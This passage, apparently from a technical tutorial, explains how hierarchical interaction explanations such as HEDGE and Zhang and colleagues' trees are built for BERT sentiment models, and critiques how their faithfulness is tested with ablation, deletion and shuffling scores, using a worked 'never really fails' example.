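These are the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index, which always equals the interaction benefit for pairs. The two differ for larger sets. The index is 1 for all three words together, because it counts only the interaction beyond that of the pairs. The interaction benefit is 3 − (−1) − 0 − (−2) = 6, because it counts every interaction inside the set, including the pairwise ones.

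When two groups merge, their new node carries the benefit of the union minus the benefits of the two groups. Zhang and colleagues choose which groups to merge by a ratio that they call the density of modeled interactions. For neighbouring groups *a* and *b*, with *a′* to the left of *a* and *b′* to the right of *b*, it is

*r(a, b)* = |*B_ab*| / (|*B_ab*| + |*B_a′a*| + |*B_bb′*| + |φ*_a*| + |φ*_b*|).

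*B_ab* is the benefit between the two groups, and φ*_a* is the Shapley value of group *a* as one player. The ratio is high when two groups interact strongly with each other compared with their interactions with outer neighbours and their own contributions. At each step, the algorithm merges the neighbouring pair with the highest ratio and recomputes the ratios, repeating until one group covers the sentence.

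| Pair | \|*B*\| of the pair | Interactions with other neighbours | Shapley values | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never, really | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.83 + 0.33 | 0.16 |
| really, fails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 + 0.83 | 0.23 |

"Really fails" merges first, with a benefit of 0.5. "Never" then joins it at the root, which carries 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. The tree correctly shows that "never" interacts strongly with the phrase "really fails", but it has no node that could show that almost all of this interaction is between "never" and "fails", with "really" playing a minor part.

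Both pairs score 0.5, so the Shapley values in the denominator decided which pair merged first. "Never" contributes 1.83 and "fails" only 0.83. If "never really" had merged first, its node would still have had the value 0.5 and the root 5.5. The same numbers therefore fit two trees, and the first grouping reflects the normalisation rather than which words belong together.

Zhang and colleagues split a node's value, such as the 5.5 at the root, into new interactions between the groups it joins and changes in the interactions within those groups. The new interactions here total 6, from the dividends of 5 and 1. The interaction within "really fails" was 0.5 only because "never" was present in half of the contexts. Without "never" it is 0, which lowers the root's value by 0.5. They report the share of new interactions as a separate metric, which here is 6/(6 + 0.5) = 0.92. A low share would mean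 that a node's value mostly reflects corrections to interactions at lower nodes.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a density of unmodeled interactions, which divides the interactions with outer neighbours by the same denominator. They acknowledge that neither density is an accurate estimate. At the merge of "really fails", the density of unmodeled interactions is 0.23, but this omits the largest interaction in the sentence, 5.5 between "never" and "fails", because those two words are not neighbours.

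### Cutting, clustering and borrowing a parse

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, which builds the tree from the top down. HEDGE starts with the whole sentence and considers each place it could be cut. For each possible cut, it computes the Shapley interaction index between the pieces on either side, treating each piece as a single player. It makes the cut with the lowest value, then repeats this on the resulting spans until only single words remain.

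For "never really fails", the cut after "never" and the cut before "fails" both score 3 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 6, so the software's tie-breaking rule determines the tree. Any cut of this phrase into two contiguous parts separates "never" from "fails".

HEDGE splits the text where the signed interaction is lowest, whereas Zhang and colleagues' bottom-up method compares absolute values, so the two methods handle redundant words in opposite ways. If "dull" and "boring" have an interaction of −4 because either word would suffice, HEDGE cuts between them before it cuts between two words that don't interact. The bottom-up method treats −4 as a strong interaction and tends to merge the two words early. HEDGE also uses the probability of the predicted class as *v*, so saturation can make two words of praise look redundant and lead HEDGE to separate them early.

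The score HEDGE displays for each span is the model's output for the predicted class minus its highest output for any other class, when the span is the only text left. If *v* stands for this difference, "really fails" gets −2 and the full phrase gets 3, so a reader can see that adding "never" changed the score from negative to positive. But these scores don't measure the interactions used to build the tree, so testing the scores does not test the interactions.

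To save computation, Chen and colleagues consider only the neighbouring spans as context. With two neighbours there are four contexts, and each candidate cut needs at most 16 model outputs. A 14-word sentence has at most 91 candidate cuts over the whole procedure, so it needs at most 1,456 outputs. But all words outside the neighbourhood are replaced with padding, so as the spans shrink, HEDGE measures interactions in sentences with only a few words left.

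Chen and colleagues argue that cutting from the top is more accurate than merging from the bottom, because the many small groups at the bottom have larger errors in their interaction scores, and early mistakes carry over into later merges. They illustrate this with "a waste of good performance", classified by an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word. Their own bottom-up variant joined "waste" and "good" only at the root, while the top-down version isolated "waste of good" halfway up. The example covers only one sentence and one network. Early mistakes also carry over when cutting from the top, since a wrong first cut constrains everything below it. The bottom-up variant used HEDGE's score, so the example doesn't test the density of Zhang and colleagues, which came later.

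Other tree-building methods use different scores to group words. Agglomerative contextual decomposition, by Singh, Murdoch and Yu, scores a phrase by tracing its contribution through the network's layers, then clusters phrases from the bottom up. Because this score uses the network's internal arithmetic, it is closer to the model's own computation than a score based on *v* alone. But the method needs tracing rules for each type of layer, and Chen and colleagues could run it on their LSTM but not on BERT.

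Jin and colleagues objected that such phrase scores still depend on the surrounding words. Their sampling-and-occlusion method replaces those words with sampled ones, removes the phrase, and averages the change in output over many samples. The result describes what a phrase contributes across contexts. In "never really fails", most samples would replace "never" with something that doesn't negate, so "fails" would probably score close to its −2. That score is a reasonable measure of how the model treats "fails" in general, but it leaves out the effect of "never" in this sentence, which a tree is supposed to show. The method has to capture that interaction when it scores the longer phrase.

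LS-Tree, by Jianbo Chen and Michael Jordan, takes its tree from a grammatical parse and computes only the interaction scores. The score for two sibling phrases measures how far their combination departs from a linear sum. Because the parse is given, the tree's shape is guaranteed to agree with grammar and carries no information about BERT. This helps a cautious reader, who has only the scores to check. In the trees of HEDGE and of Zhang and colleagues, the shape is also a claim about the model.

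### The adjacency assumption

Nearly all these methods group only contiguous spans. HEDGE's appendix contains a positive review with the words "never fails", and Chen and colleagues attribute BERT's correct prediction to the interaction between them. The restriction does no harm in this case because the two words are adjacent. If the phrase were "never really fails", a tree over contiguous spans could join "never" and "fails" only in a node that also contains "really". Only 13 of the 91 word pairs in a 14-word sentence are adjacent.

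Some later tree-building methods drop the adjacency rule, but Zhang and colleagues defend it with a check on SST-2. At each merge, they counted an error if any non-adjacent pair had a higher density than the best adjacent pair.

| Network | First merge | Second merge | Third merge | Fourth merge | Fifth merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CNN | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
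| ELMo | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| LSTM | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The LSTM and the LSTM-based ELMo do worse than BERT, and the CNN, which combines words within short windows, lies in between. BERT's result looks almost conclusive, but the comparison measures adjacent and distant pairs differently. For two distant groups *a* and *c*, the denominator includes the interactions of each with both of its neighbours, up to four terms, while for adjacent groups it includes only the interactions with the two outer neighbours. The extra terms lower the density of every distant pair.

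For example, suppose every neighbour interaction and every Shapley value equals 1. An adjacent pair with an interaction of 1 then has a density of 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.20. A distant pair with the same interaction has a density of only 1/(1 + 4 + 2) = 0.14, and would need an interaction of 1.5 to match the adjacent pair. A distant pair could therefore have an interaction 40% stronger than that of the best adjacent pair and still have a lower density, so the check would count merging the adjacent pair as correct.

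The check does detect very strong distant interactions. For "never" and "fails", the density is 5.5/(5.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.83 + 0.83) = 0.60, well above the 0.23 of "really fails", so this sentence would count as an error. The low rates for BERT therefore show that such cases rarely come first in the merging order on SST-2, but not that distant interactions are negligible. The check considers only the strongest pair at each step and covers only five of the 13 merges in a 14-word sentence. A fairer version would use the same denominator for all pairs or compare the interaction benefits directly.

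Evidence from Archipelago, a method without the adjacency rule, supports the opposite conclusion. The method, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu present in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, measures the interaction between every pair of words in two contexts, one with all other words present and one with all of them absent, then averages the squares of the two values. This gives (6² + 5²)/2 = 30.5 for "never" and "fails", and (1² + 0²)/2 = 0.5 for each of the other pairs. Squaring discards the sign, but it also prevents opposite effects from cancelling, so every pair scores 1 instead of 0 in the example where two of three praising words suffice.

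Tsang and colleagues applied this to BERT on SST, the film-review data from which SST-2 derives. One of the few randomly chosen test sentences calls a film lousy and then both unwatchable and unlistenable. Its three strongest pairs include "lousy" and a distant "un". The sample is too small to show how common such links are, but it shows that BERT's strongest interactions are sometimes long-range. This need not contradict the error rates above, because Archipelago does not divide by the contributions of the words or by their other interactions.

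Tsang and colleagues use only two contexts, assuming that real words and blanks rarely combine to produce effects of their own. They report that adding more random contexts left the list of strongest pairs largely unchanged. The approach also takes little computation, since 14 words require 106 inputs per context, or 212 in all.

The drawback of this freedom is that Archipelago's output has no nesting. It merges any selected pairs that share a word, which produces a set of separate groups. In the example, selecting only the strongest pair gives "never … fails" and leaves "really" by itself. Selecting one more pair puts all three words into a single group. The user chooses how many pairs to select and can use a slider in the interface to see how the groups change. A contiguous tree avoids this choice and is easier to draw, but neither advantage is a reason to think BERT combines neighbouring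 words first.

### How many samples, and when to skip sampling

For most sentences, researchers estimate Shapley values by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which words can be added, instead of all of them. If the words did not interact, every order would give the same changes in score and one order would be enough. In "never really fails", adding "never" changes the score by −1 in three of the six orders, by 5 in two and by 4 in one. The standard error of its estimated Shapley value is about 0.29 with 100 random orders and about 0.09 with 1,000.

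Zhang and colleagues measured this instability for trained networks. They estimated the Shapley values of each sentence twice and divided the length of the difference between the two results by their average length. The values became stable at about 1,000 samples. The interaction benefits were also close to their exact values beyond 1,000 samples, but they could check this only on sentences of at most ten words. The estimates for BERT were much less stable and had larger errors than those for the other networks. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 samples for their later analysis of how words contribute.

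They attribute the instability to BERT encoding more complex interactions. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the orders disagree because of interactions. But the estimates measure BERT's response to padded sentences. If padding in mid-sentence makes the output erratic, that also produces interactions in *v* and increases the sampling error. The instability shows that *v* is far from additive, but not whether language or padding is responsible. Repeating the measurement with mask tokens or attention masking would help separate the two.

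The tree can also be unstable even when each Shapley value is stable. The benefit of a pair combines three Shapley values from three different games, each with its own error, and the merging order depends on ratios of these benefits. In the example, suppose that sampling estimates the benefit of "never really" as 0.75 instead of 0.5 and gets everything else right. The density of "never really" then rises to 0.22, that of "really fails" falls to 0.21, and the algorithm builds the other tree. An error of 0.25, on a score that ranges from −2 to 3, is enough to change which words are grouped together. Anyone who publishes a sampled tree should therefore build it several times with different random orders and report how often each node recurs.

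For short sentences, one can avoid sampling error by computing BERT's output once for every mask. The resulting table of *v* is enough to calculate every index, every interaction benefit and the whole tree, because all the games in this section use the same table, including those with fused or missing words. For 14 words, this takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 inputs. Sampling saves little computation at that length. If each sample is one random order of the words, it requires 13 inputs besides the full and the empty sentence, so 1,000 samples require up to 13,000 inputs. That covers the Shapley values of only one game, and the interaction benefits need more.

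The running time doubles with each additional word. At an assumed speed of 1,000 short inputs per second, 14 words take 16 seconds, 20 words take 17 minutes, and 25 words take more than nine hours. Calculating the interaction scores from the outputs used to be an obstacle too. In *TT-FSI*, Kim and Lee (2026) reorganised the Faith-Shap calculation so that scoring all sets of up to three features takes about eight seconds for 20 features. The exact mode of an existing library ran out of memory from 16 features on. They tested their method on tabular data with small, fast models. It still needs the model's output for every mask, and they put its practical limit at about 25 features. For BERT, running the network on all those masks takes longer than calculating the scores.

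A common shortcut for longer sentences is to compute exact interactions among only a few selected words. For a CNN-based sentiment classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues used a gradient-based attribution method to find the influential words, then computed Shapley-Taylor scores for those words only. This selection can drop a word that matters only through its interactions. In one of their examples, a review that begins "A crisp psychological drama", the word "A" had almost no effect by itself, but its interaction with "crisp" accounted for 0.48 of the total change in the score. The first step happened to keep "A", but an attribution method that judged each word in isolation would have discarded it. Methods for long inputs that search directly for a small number of large interactions, without choosing words beforehand, avoid this risk.

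## Testing whether the tree predicts BERT under ablation

An interaction tree is a diagram with numbers on its nodes, so one must convert it into a formula for *v(S)* before using it to predict BERT's output when words are missing. The test result then depends on which masks one uses and which rival formulas one compares this formula with.

### Turning the tree into a formula

In the fixed reading, each word keeps the score it has when it is the only word left, and each node adds its interaction only if all the words beneath it are present:

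*v̂(S)* = *v(∅)* + Σ [*v(a)* − *v(∅)*] + Σ *I(H)*.

The first sum runs over the words *a* in *S*, and the second over the nodes *H* whose words are all in *S*. The simplest value for *I(H)* is the node's score when its words are the only text left, minus the same scores for the two groups it joins, plus *v(∅)*. HEDGE displays scores of this kind for its spans. Zhang and colleagues instead give each node the change in interaction benefit, which averages over contexts and also fits into the formula. With either value, the formula is exact for the full sentence.

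Removing words breaks the tree into fragments, each of which is either a complete node or a single word. Under the fixed reading with the simplest values, the surrogate models BERT by adding up the fragments' scores as if the fragments did not interact.

The fitted reading keeps the same terms but replaces the numbers on the tree with weights fitted by least squares to BERT's outputs on a set of masks. Each word and each inner node gets one weight, so a 14-word sentence, which has 13 inner nodes, needs 28 weights including the constant.

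The fixed reading tests the explanation as published, including its scores, while the fitted reading tests only whether the tree groups the right words. A tree that does badly on the first test and well on the second has useful groups but the wrong scores for them.

### The three-word example on all eight masks

In "never really fails", the tree joins "really" and "fails" first and adds "never" at the root. The lower node has an interaction of −2 − 0 − (−2) = 0, and the root has 3 − (−1) − (−2) = 6. The last three columns of this table show surrogates fitted to all eight masks.

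| Words kept | Model | Fixed tree | Words only | Tree | Words plus "never–fails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −0.83 | −0.13 |
| never | −1 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.17 | −1.13 |
| really | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −0.83 | 0.13 |
| fails | −2 | −2 | −0.75 | −0.33 | −2.13 |
| never, really | −1 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.17 | −0.88 |
| never, fails | 2 | −3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 2.38 |
| really, fails | −2 | −2 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −1.88 |
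| all three | 3 | 3 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 2.63 |
| Fitted parameters | – | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| R² | – | −0.09 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

The fixed tree predicts the model's score correctly on seven of the eight masks, including the full sentence. With only "really" masked, the root is incomplete, so the surrogate adds −1 and −2 and predicts −3, while the model gives 2. The eight scores have a mean of −0.125, and their squared deviations from the mean sum to 22.875. The single error of 5 gives R² = 1 − 25/22.875 = −0.09, slightly worse than always predicting the mean. With the interaction benefits of Zhang and colleagues as node values, the surrogate is also off by 0.5 on "really fails", and R² is −0.10.

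Fitting can make a large difference to single-word scores too. On these masks, the Shapley values of the three words, used as fixed scores, give an R² of −0.60, while fitted word weights give 0.32. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that for real models too, Shapley-based scores can have an R² below zero on inputs where the LASSO, a linear fit that pushes small weights to zero, does much better. A fitted tree should therefore be compared with fitted word weights, since beating raw Shapley values may only show the benefit of fitting.

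The fitted tree does better than the words alone but worse than a formula that has a term for the pair "never" and "fails" and one fewer parameter. The other contiguous tree, which joins "never" and "really" first, also reaches 0.64. A tree that joins "never" and "fails" first would reproduce all eight scores, so the adjacency rule causes all of the loss in this example.

These R² values measure how closely each form can fit the eight scores, not how accurately it predicts masks left out of the fit. With six parameters, the tree would fit even random scores fairly well. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, it would reach an average R² of 5/7, or 0.71, which is higher than the 0.64 it reaches here. The words alone would average 0.43 and the formula with the pair 0.57. Only the formula with the pair does better on the actual scores than it would on average with random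 ones.

Holding out one mask changes the ranking of the three formulas. When they are fitted to the other seven masks and used to predict the score for "never … fails", the words alone give 0, the tree gives −3, and the words plus the pair give 3. The correct score is 2. The tree predicts this mask worse than the words alone do, even though it fits all eight masks better. This is a single mask chosen to illustrate the problem, so a real test needs longer sentences and many held-out masks.

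### Two sets of masks

One set of masks should remove only one to three words, so that the input stays close to the original sentence. A 14-word sentence has 469 such masks, few enough to run them all. The other set should keep or remove each word with equal probability, so half the words are missing on average. These uniform masks cover the whole range of *v*, but only about 3% of them remove three or fewer words. A good score on uniform masks is therefore weak evidence about small changes to the sentence.

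The two sets also test different parts of the tree, because a node's term counts only when all its words are present. For a 14-word sentence, the share of masks that leave a node complete depends on its size:

| Words under the node | Complete when two words are missing | Complete under uniform masks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 25% |
| 4 | 49% | 6% |
| 7 | 23% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.1% |

Under uniform masks, the upper half of the tree hardly affects the prediction, so the test mostly measures whether the word scores and the smallest groups are right. Masks that remove two or three words give the larger nodes more influence, so they test nesting better. They are also less open to the objection that BERT is responding to strange input.

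The test must include masks that remove more than one word. A sentence of *n* words has *n* + 1 masks with at most one word missing, and an additive formula has *n* + 1 parameters, so it fits all of them exactly even if the words interact strongly. Mayne and colleagues make a similar criticism of faithfulness tests that vary one concept at a time, and they let up to two features change. They also warn against moving too far from the original input, because in their setup a distant question tests what the observer knows about the model's beliefs instead of the content of the explanation.

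Longer sentences require sampling the nearby masks. In *Can I trust you more?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) first draw the number of features to change, then choose which ones at random, and they give more weight to samples close to the original. Without the first step, most samples would be missing about half the words.

For uniform masks, Kang and colleagues score each explanation on 10,000 random masks per input, and Butler and colleagues use 1,000. Short inputs have few enough masks to run them all. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) does this for an example with 64 masks, in both the 12-layer BERT and the larger version.

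Within each set, one should fit the weights on some masks and compute R² on the rest. The two R² values are not directly comparable, because *v* usually varies less near the original sentence and the same average error therefore gives a lower R² there.

### Rival formulas

The first comparison is between the tree and the additive word model, fitted to the same masks. If the tree does not predict BERT's output on held-out masks better than the additive model does, its nodes add nothing to the prediction. Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, measured additivity differently. They fitted word weights to each network's outputs on the phrases of a grammatical parse, then correlated these weights with the coefficients of a linear bag-of-words classifier. On SST the average correlation was 0.465 for BERT, 0.580 for an LSTM and 0.591 for a CNN, and they conclude that BERT is the most nonlinear of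 the three. But a perfectly additive network would also have a low correlation if its word weights differed from the classifier's. The held-out R² of an additive surrogate measures additivity more directly.

A tree has more weights than the word model, so some of its advantage could come from the extra terms rather than the grouping. Random trees control for this because they have the same number of terms. One can draw a hundred at random from the 742,900 contiguous binary trees over 14 words, fit each to the same masks, and report how many the interaction tree beats.

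*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows why this control matters. Ju and colleagues built hierarchies for BERT by merging words that need not be adjacent, and also merged groups at random for comparison. They then replaced the top-ranked words with padding and measured how fast accuracy fell. On SST-2, the random hierarchy did slightly better than word-only explanations at some cutoffs. They suggest that in short sentences a random group has a good chance of containing a meaningful combination. On MNLI, where the model compares two sentences, random merging did not help.

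A right-branching tree is a harder baseline to beat. It joins the last two words and then adds one word at a time, moving left, without using the model. English grammar often has this shape. On SST-2, Zhang and colleagues compared trees with the output of a grammatical parser. The right-branching tree scored an F1 of 47.35, compared with 17.67 for the trees from BERT and 16.32 for random trees. If a right-branching tree predicts BERT's outputs as well as the interaction tree does, the grouping could have been found without analysing BERT. The two trees are identical for "never really fails", so that example cannot show which predicts better.

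Another control builds a tree from a copy of BERT with random weights, using the same sentence and removal rule, then fits that tree's terms to the trained BERT's outputs. If this tree predicts those outputs as well as the original tree does, the original grouping probably reflects word positions, the replacement for removed words, or biases of the tree-building algorithm. The comparison should use several random networks. How well a random tree predicts its own network is irrelevant, because an untrained network may respond to removed words in a very simple way.

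The last rival model doesn't require the words in a set to be adjacent or the sets to be nested. The training masks are used to select as many word sets as the tree has inner nodes, for example those with the largest estimated interactions, and each set gets one weight. A 14-word sentence has 13 such sets and again 28 weights in total. If these sets predict better than the tree, a tree over neighbouring words was the wrong form for BERT's interactions.

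Ju and colleagues tested adjacency separately by restricting their own method to neighbouring groups. The unrestricted version did better at every cutoff on both tasks. In one MNLI example, BERT predicts that the first sentence entails the second, and the important words are "has a" in one sentence and "available" in the other. The comparison supports dropping the adjacency rule, but it was made by removing top-ranked words, so it does not show how accurately either hierarchy predicts BERT's outputs on other masks.

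### What to report

R² should be reported with label agreement, the share of held-out masks on which the surrogate and BERT choose the same class, because the two measures can rank surrogates differently. If *v* is the gap between the positive and negative scores, its sign decides the class, and six of the eight masks in the example have a clear class. The fixed tree matches BERT's class on five of them and the fitted word model on only four, although the word model has the higher R². Squaring gives the tree's one large error a lot of weight in R², but that error changes only one label.

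Label agreement needs its own baseline, because always answering "negative" would also get four of the six masks right. The problem is worse when masks remove only a few words. Removing two words from a clearly positive review will seldom change BERT's answer, so a surrogate that always predicts "positive" will usually agree with BERT. Mayne and colleagues balance their test questions so that both answers occur. With masks, one can report agreement separately for those that change BERT's class and those that do not.

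Comparisons between two surrogates should be paired by sentence, because some sentences are easier to predict than others for every method. For each sentence, one subtracts the rival's R² from the tree's, then computes a confidence interval for the average difference. Suppose the average difference is 0.03 over 200 sentences, and each method's R² has a standard deviation of 0.25 across sentences. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.03 ± 0.05, which includes zero. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the paired interval is about 0.03 ± 0.02, which excludes zero.

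If one computes the interval by resampling, one should resample whole sentences, because a thousand masks of one sentence all test the same tree and so are not independent evidence about the method.

### Removing chosen pairs

The tree can score well on average over random masks even if it is wrong about the interactions a reader would notice. A more direct test is to remove two words, first separately and then together, while keeping all the other words, and compute how much the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is present.

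In the fixed reading, the tree's prediction for this quantity is the sum of the interactions at all nodes that contain both words. In the example, only the root contains both "never" and "fails", so the prediction for that pair is 6. The prediction for each of the other two pairs is also 6, because the root contains them too and the lower node adds nothing.

| Pair removed | Without the first word | Without the second word | Without both | Measured interaction | Fixed tree |
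|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails | −2 | −1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| never, really | −2 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 6 |
| really, fails | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 6 |

The tree's prediction is right for one pair and far too high for the other two. The same problem can affect any sentence, because the root contains every pair of words. A large interaction there implies a large interaction between all pairs unless lower nodes cancel it. A 14-word sentence has 91 pairs, and most readers would not interpret the tree as implying a large interaction for each one.

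Before running BERT on the masks, one should list the word pairs for which the tree implies a strong interaction and those for which it implies almost none, and record the expected signs. The words in a pair should be about as far apart in one list as in the other. Otherwise, a tree that only reflects the tendency of neighbouring words to interact would pass. Testing every pair takes little computation, so one can then report the rank correlation between predicted and measured interactions over all pairs.

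### How the test can mislead

Test masks can leak into the construction of the tree even when fitting and scoring use different masks. Estimating the Shapley values of even one game from 2,000 random orders of 14 words covers more than 40% of the masks that keep seven words and nearly all of those that keep three. A tree built from these estimates has already used many of the outputs it is supposed to predict. To prevent this, the test masks must be set aside before the tree is built, and interactions estimated only from differences between BERT's outputs on the remaining masks. The masks for single words, complete nodes and the full sentence should stay out of the test set, because the fixed reading uses their scores directly.

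Using the same removal rule for fitting and scoring is a problem that is harder to notice. If each padding token lowers BERT's score by roughly the same amount, a surrogate can learn this and predict padded sentences well, even on held-out masks. Its score would then partly reflect BERT's response to padding. One should therefore also fit the surrogate with one rule and score it with another, such as deletion. The score will usually fall, and some of the fall is expected because the two rules define different functions *v*. A useful benchmark is how well BERT's own outputs under the first rule predict its outputs under the second. If they predict them poorly, a low score for the surrogate is weak evidence against the tree.

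An average R² can also hide sentences on which the method failed. Nine sentences at 0.95 and one at −0.50 average about 0.81. Because R² has no lower limit, one sentence can also pull down an otherwise high average, as when nine sentences at 0.90 and one at −8.10 average zero. Very low values often come from sentences where *v* hardly varies, so even small errors are relatively large. It is better to publish the median, the share of sentences with R² below zero, and the share on which the tree does worse than the additive model.

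Both the training set and the test set need enough masks. With 28 weights and only 28 training masks, the formula can usually fit the training outputs exactly, including patterns that don't hold for other masks. Even with thousands of uniform masks, the root's weight remains undetermined unless the full sentence is among them. A penalty on large weights helps, and one can choose its strength by cross-validation within the training masks. A five-word node is complete in only about three of every 100 uniform masks, so a small test set may provide almost no evidence about it.

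Butler and colleagues repeated their comparison with training sets of 2 to 8 times *n* log₂ *n* masks, or about 107 to 426 masks for 14 words. Varying the size shows whether a method's disadvantage disappears with more data or comes from the method's form.

### The nearest published tests

A brief literature search found no published held-out ablation test on BERT of either Zhang and colleagues' trees or HEDGE's. Such a test may exist, but neither original paper contains one. For BERT, Chen and colleagues removed the words that scored highest at the bottom of HEDGE's tree and shuffled the words in its most important span. Neither procedure uses the tree's nesting to predict an output.

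Chen and colleagues also asked annotators to guess a model's classification of a film review from the review's highest-scoring feature, limited to five words. Their guesses matched BERT's output for 75% of 100 reviews, compared with 84% for the CNN and 89% for the LSTM. But the annotators were guessing the output for the complete review, not for one with words missing, and they could again draw on their own knowledge of English.

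The closest precedent is Mahé, a method by Tsang, Sun and colleagues that starts with a linear formula for the words and adds one interacting set at each level of a hierarchy. To explain an LSTM sentiment model, they generated 5,000 altered versions of each sentence, using 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Over randomly selected inputs, the average squared error on the test portion fell from 0.101 with words alone to 0.056 with one interaction and 0.024 with the full hierarchy. For the sentence "a very average science fiction film", R² rose from 0.519 at the first level to 0.923 at the last.

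These results show that a hierarchy of interactions can predict a network's outputs on altered sentences much better than word scores can, although the averages include only the inputs where Mahé detected an interaction (at least 80% of them). The results are less informative about how compact such a hierarchy is, because each interaction term is a small neural network that can assign a different value to every combination of its words. A set of three words can have eight values, whereas a node in the fitted tree has one weight. Mahé's sets also need not be contiguous, so its success with an LSTM does not show that a contiguous tree would predict BERT.

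## Reading the published deletion and shuffling scores

Published support for interaction trees of BERT comes from simpler tests than held-out prediction. Researchers remove the words that an explanation scores highest, or scramble one phrase, and record how far BERT's confidence falls. Each method gets a single number, which makes ranking easy, but most of these numbers would be the same if the tree had a different shape.

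### What each score measures

For a sentence *x*, let *p(x)* be the probability of the class that BERT predicts when it sees the whole sentence. Chen and colleagues average the fall in this probability over *N* sentences:

AOPC(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ [*p(x)* − *p(x* without its top *k*% of words)].

A higher value is better. Although the name refers to an area, this formula measures one point on the curve. Their other deletion measure replaces the words with padding and takes a logarithm:

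Log-odds(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ log [*p(x* with its top *k*% of words padded) / *p(x)*].

Here a lower value is better. The name is misleading, because the formula compares two probabilities and never uses the odds *p*/(1 − *p*).

AOPC and log-odds can rank methods differently. Suppose BERT assigns its predicted class a probability of 0.98 for each of two reviews. Removing the top words chosen by one method lowers both probabilities to 0.49, which gives an AOPC of 0.49 and a log-odds score of −0.69. Removing those chosen by another method lowers one probability to 0.01 and leaves the other unchanged, which gives 0.485 and −2.29. The first method scores slightly better on AOPC, but the second scores much better on log-odds, where lower is better.

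Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when one removes the words in an explanation, so AOPC is an average of comprehensiveness scores. Sufficiency measures whether the prediction stays the same when one keeps only those words. The two often conflict when words interact. In the invented "never really fails" example, "never" is comprehensive because removing it turns the prediction from positive to negative, but it isn't sufficient because it also gets a negative score by itself. In a review where either "brilliant" or "funny" is enough for a positive prediction, "brilliant" is sufficient but not comprehensive, because "funny" remains when one removes "brilliant".

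The cohesion score is the average fall in *p* when the words of the highest-scoring span are removed and reinserted, one at a time, at random positions among the remaining words. The shuffled sentence therefore keeps all its words. The average is taken over 100 such shuffles per sentence.

| Score | Change to the sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC and log-odds | remove the top-scored words | the ranking of words |
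| Comprehensiveness | remove the explanation's words | whether the prediction needs them |
| Sufficiency | keep only the explanation's words | whether they are enough |
| Cohesion | scatter the words of one span | whether their arrangement matters |

### HEDGE's result belongs to its word scores

Chen and colleagues compared HEDGE with six methods that score single words. Leave-one-out scores a word by the fall in probability when that word alone is missing. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on randomly altered copies of the sentence and uses the weights as word scores. The other four approximate Shapley values. SampleShapley and KernelSHAP do so by sampling, and L-Shapley and C-Shapley by restricting the context to nearby words. These are the results for BERT on SST-2 with 20% of the words removed:

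| Method | AOPC | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.479 | −0.862 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | −0.723 |
| SampleShapley | 0.462 | −0.836 |
| L-Shapley | 0.435 | −0.809 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.411 | −0.765 |
| C-Shapley | 0.410 | −0.754 |
| LIME | 0.134 | −0.186 |

HEDGE leads on both measures, but this result doesn't depend on its tree. To make the methods comparable, Chen and colleagues ranked only the single words at the bottom of the hierarchy. HEDGE scores each word by the model's margin when all other text is removed, regardless of where it cut the sentence. A tree with random cuts would therefore end in the same words with the same scores, and would also reach 0.479.

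These word scores can fail on the kind of sentence where a tree would be useful. If *v* in "never really fails" is the gap between the positive and negative scores, the full sentence has a 0.95 probability of being positive.

| Word | Score when alone | Fall in *v* when removed | Probability of "positive" after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | 5 | 0.12 |
| really | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| fails | −2 | 4 | 0.27 |

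HEDGE would rank "really" first, although deleting it lowers the probability by only 0.07. Leave-one-out would choose "never", because deleting it lowers the probability by 0.83. But if either of two words of praise would be enough to support the prediction, leave-one-out gives both low scores, because deleting one changes little even though deleting both would change the prediction. Film reviews often repeat their verdict, which may be why HEDGE does better when several words are deleted.

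When fewer words are deleted, leave-one-out sometimes beats HEDGE. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the way leave-one-out picks single keywords matches the metric. If the test deletes one word and uses the same removal rule as leave-one-out, no other method can beat it, because leave-one-out picks the word whose removal lowers the model's score most. Deleting 10% of a 14-word sentence removes only one or two words, so a test at that level partly measures how closely each method agrees with leave-one-out.

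The lead of 0.015 at 20% is also small. Over the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, it amounts to about 27 sentences in which deleting the words HEDGE selects overturns a confident prediction and deleting those leave-one-out selects does not. If the two methods produced opposite outcomes of this kind in 10% of the sentences, a 95% interval for the difference would be roughly 0.015 ± 0.015, which would barely exclude zero. SampleShapley and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity but differ by 0.051, so the choice of estimator can change the score by more than the gap between HEDGE and its closest rivals. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples for SampleShapley, well below the roughly 1,000 at which Zhang and colleagues found Shapley values to be stable.

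### LIME's two reputations

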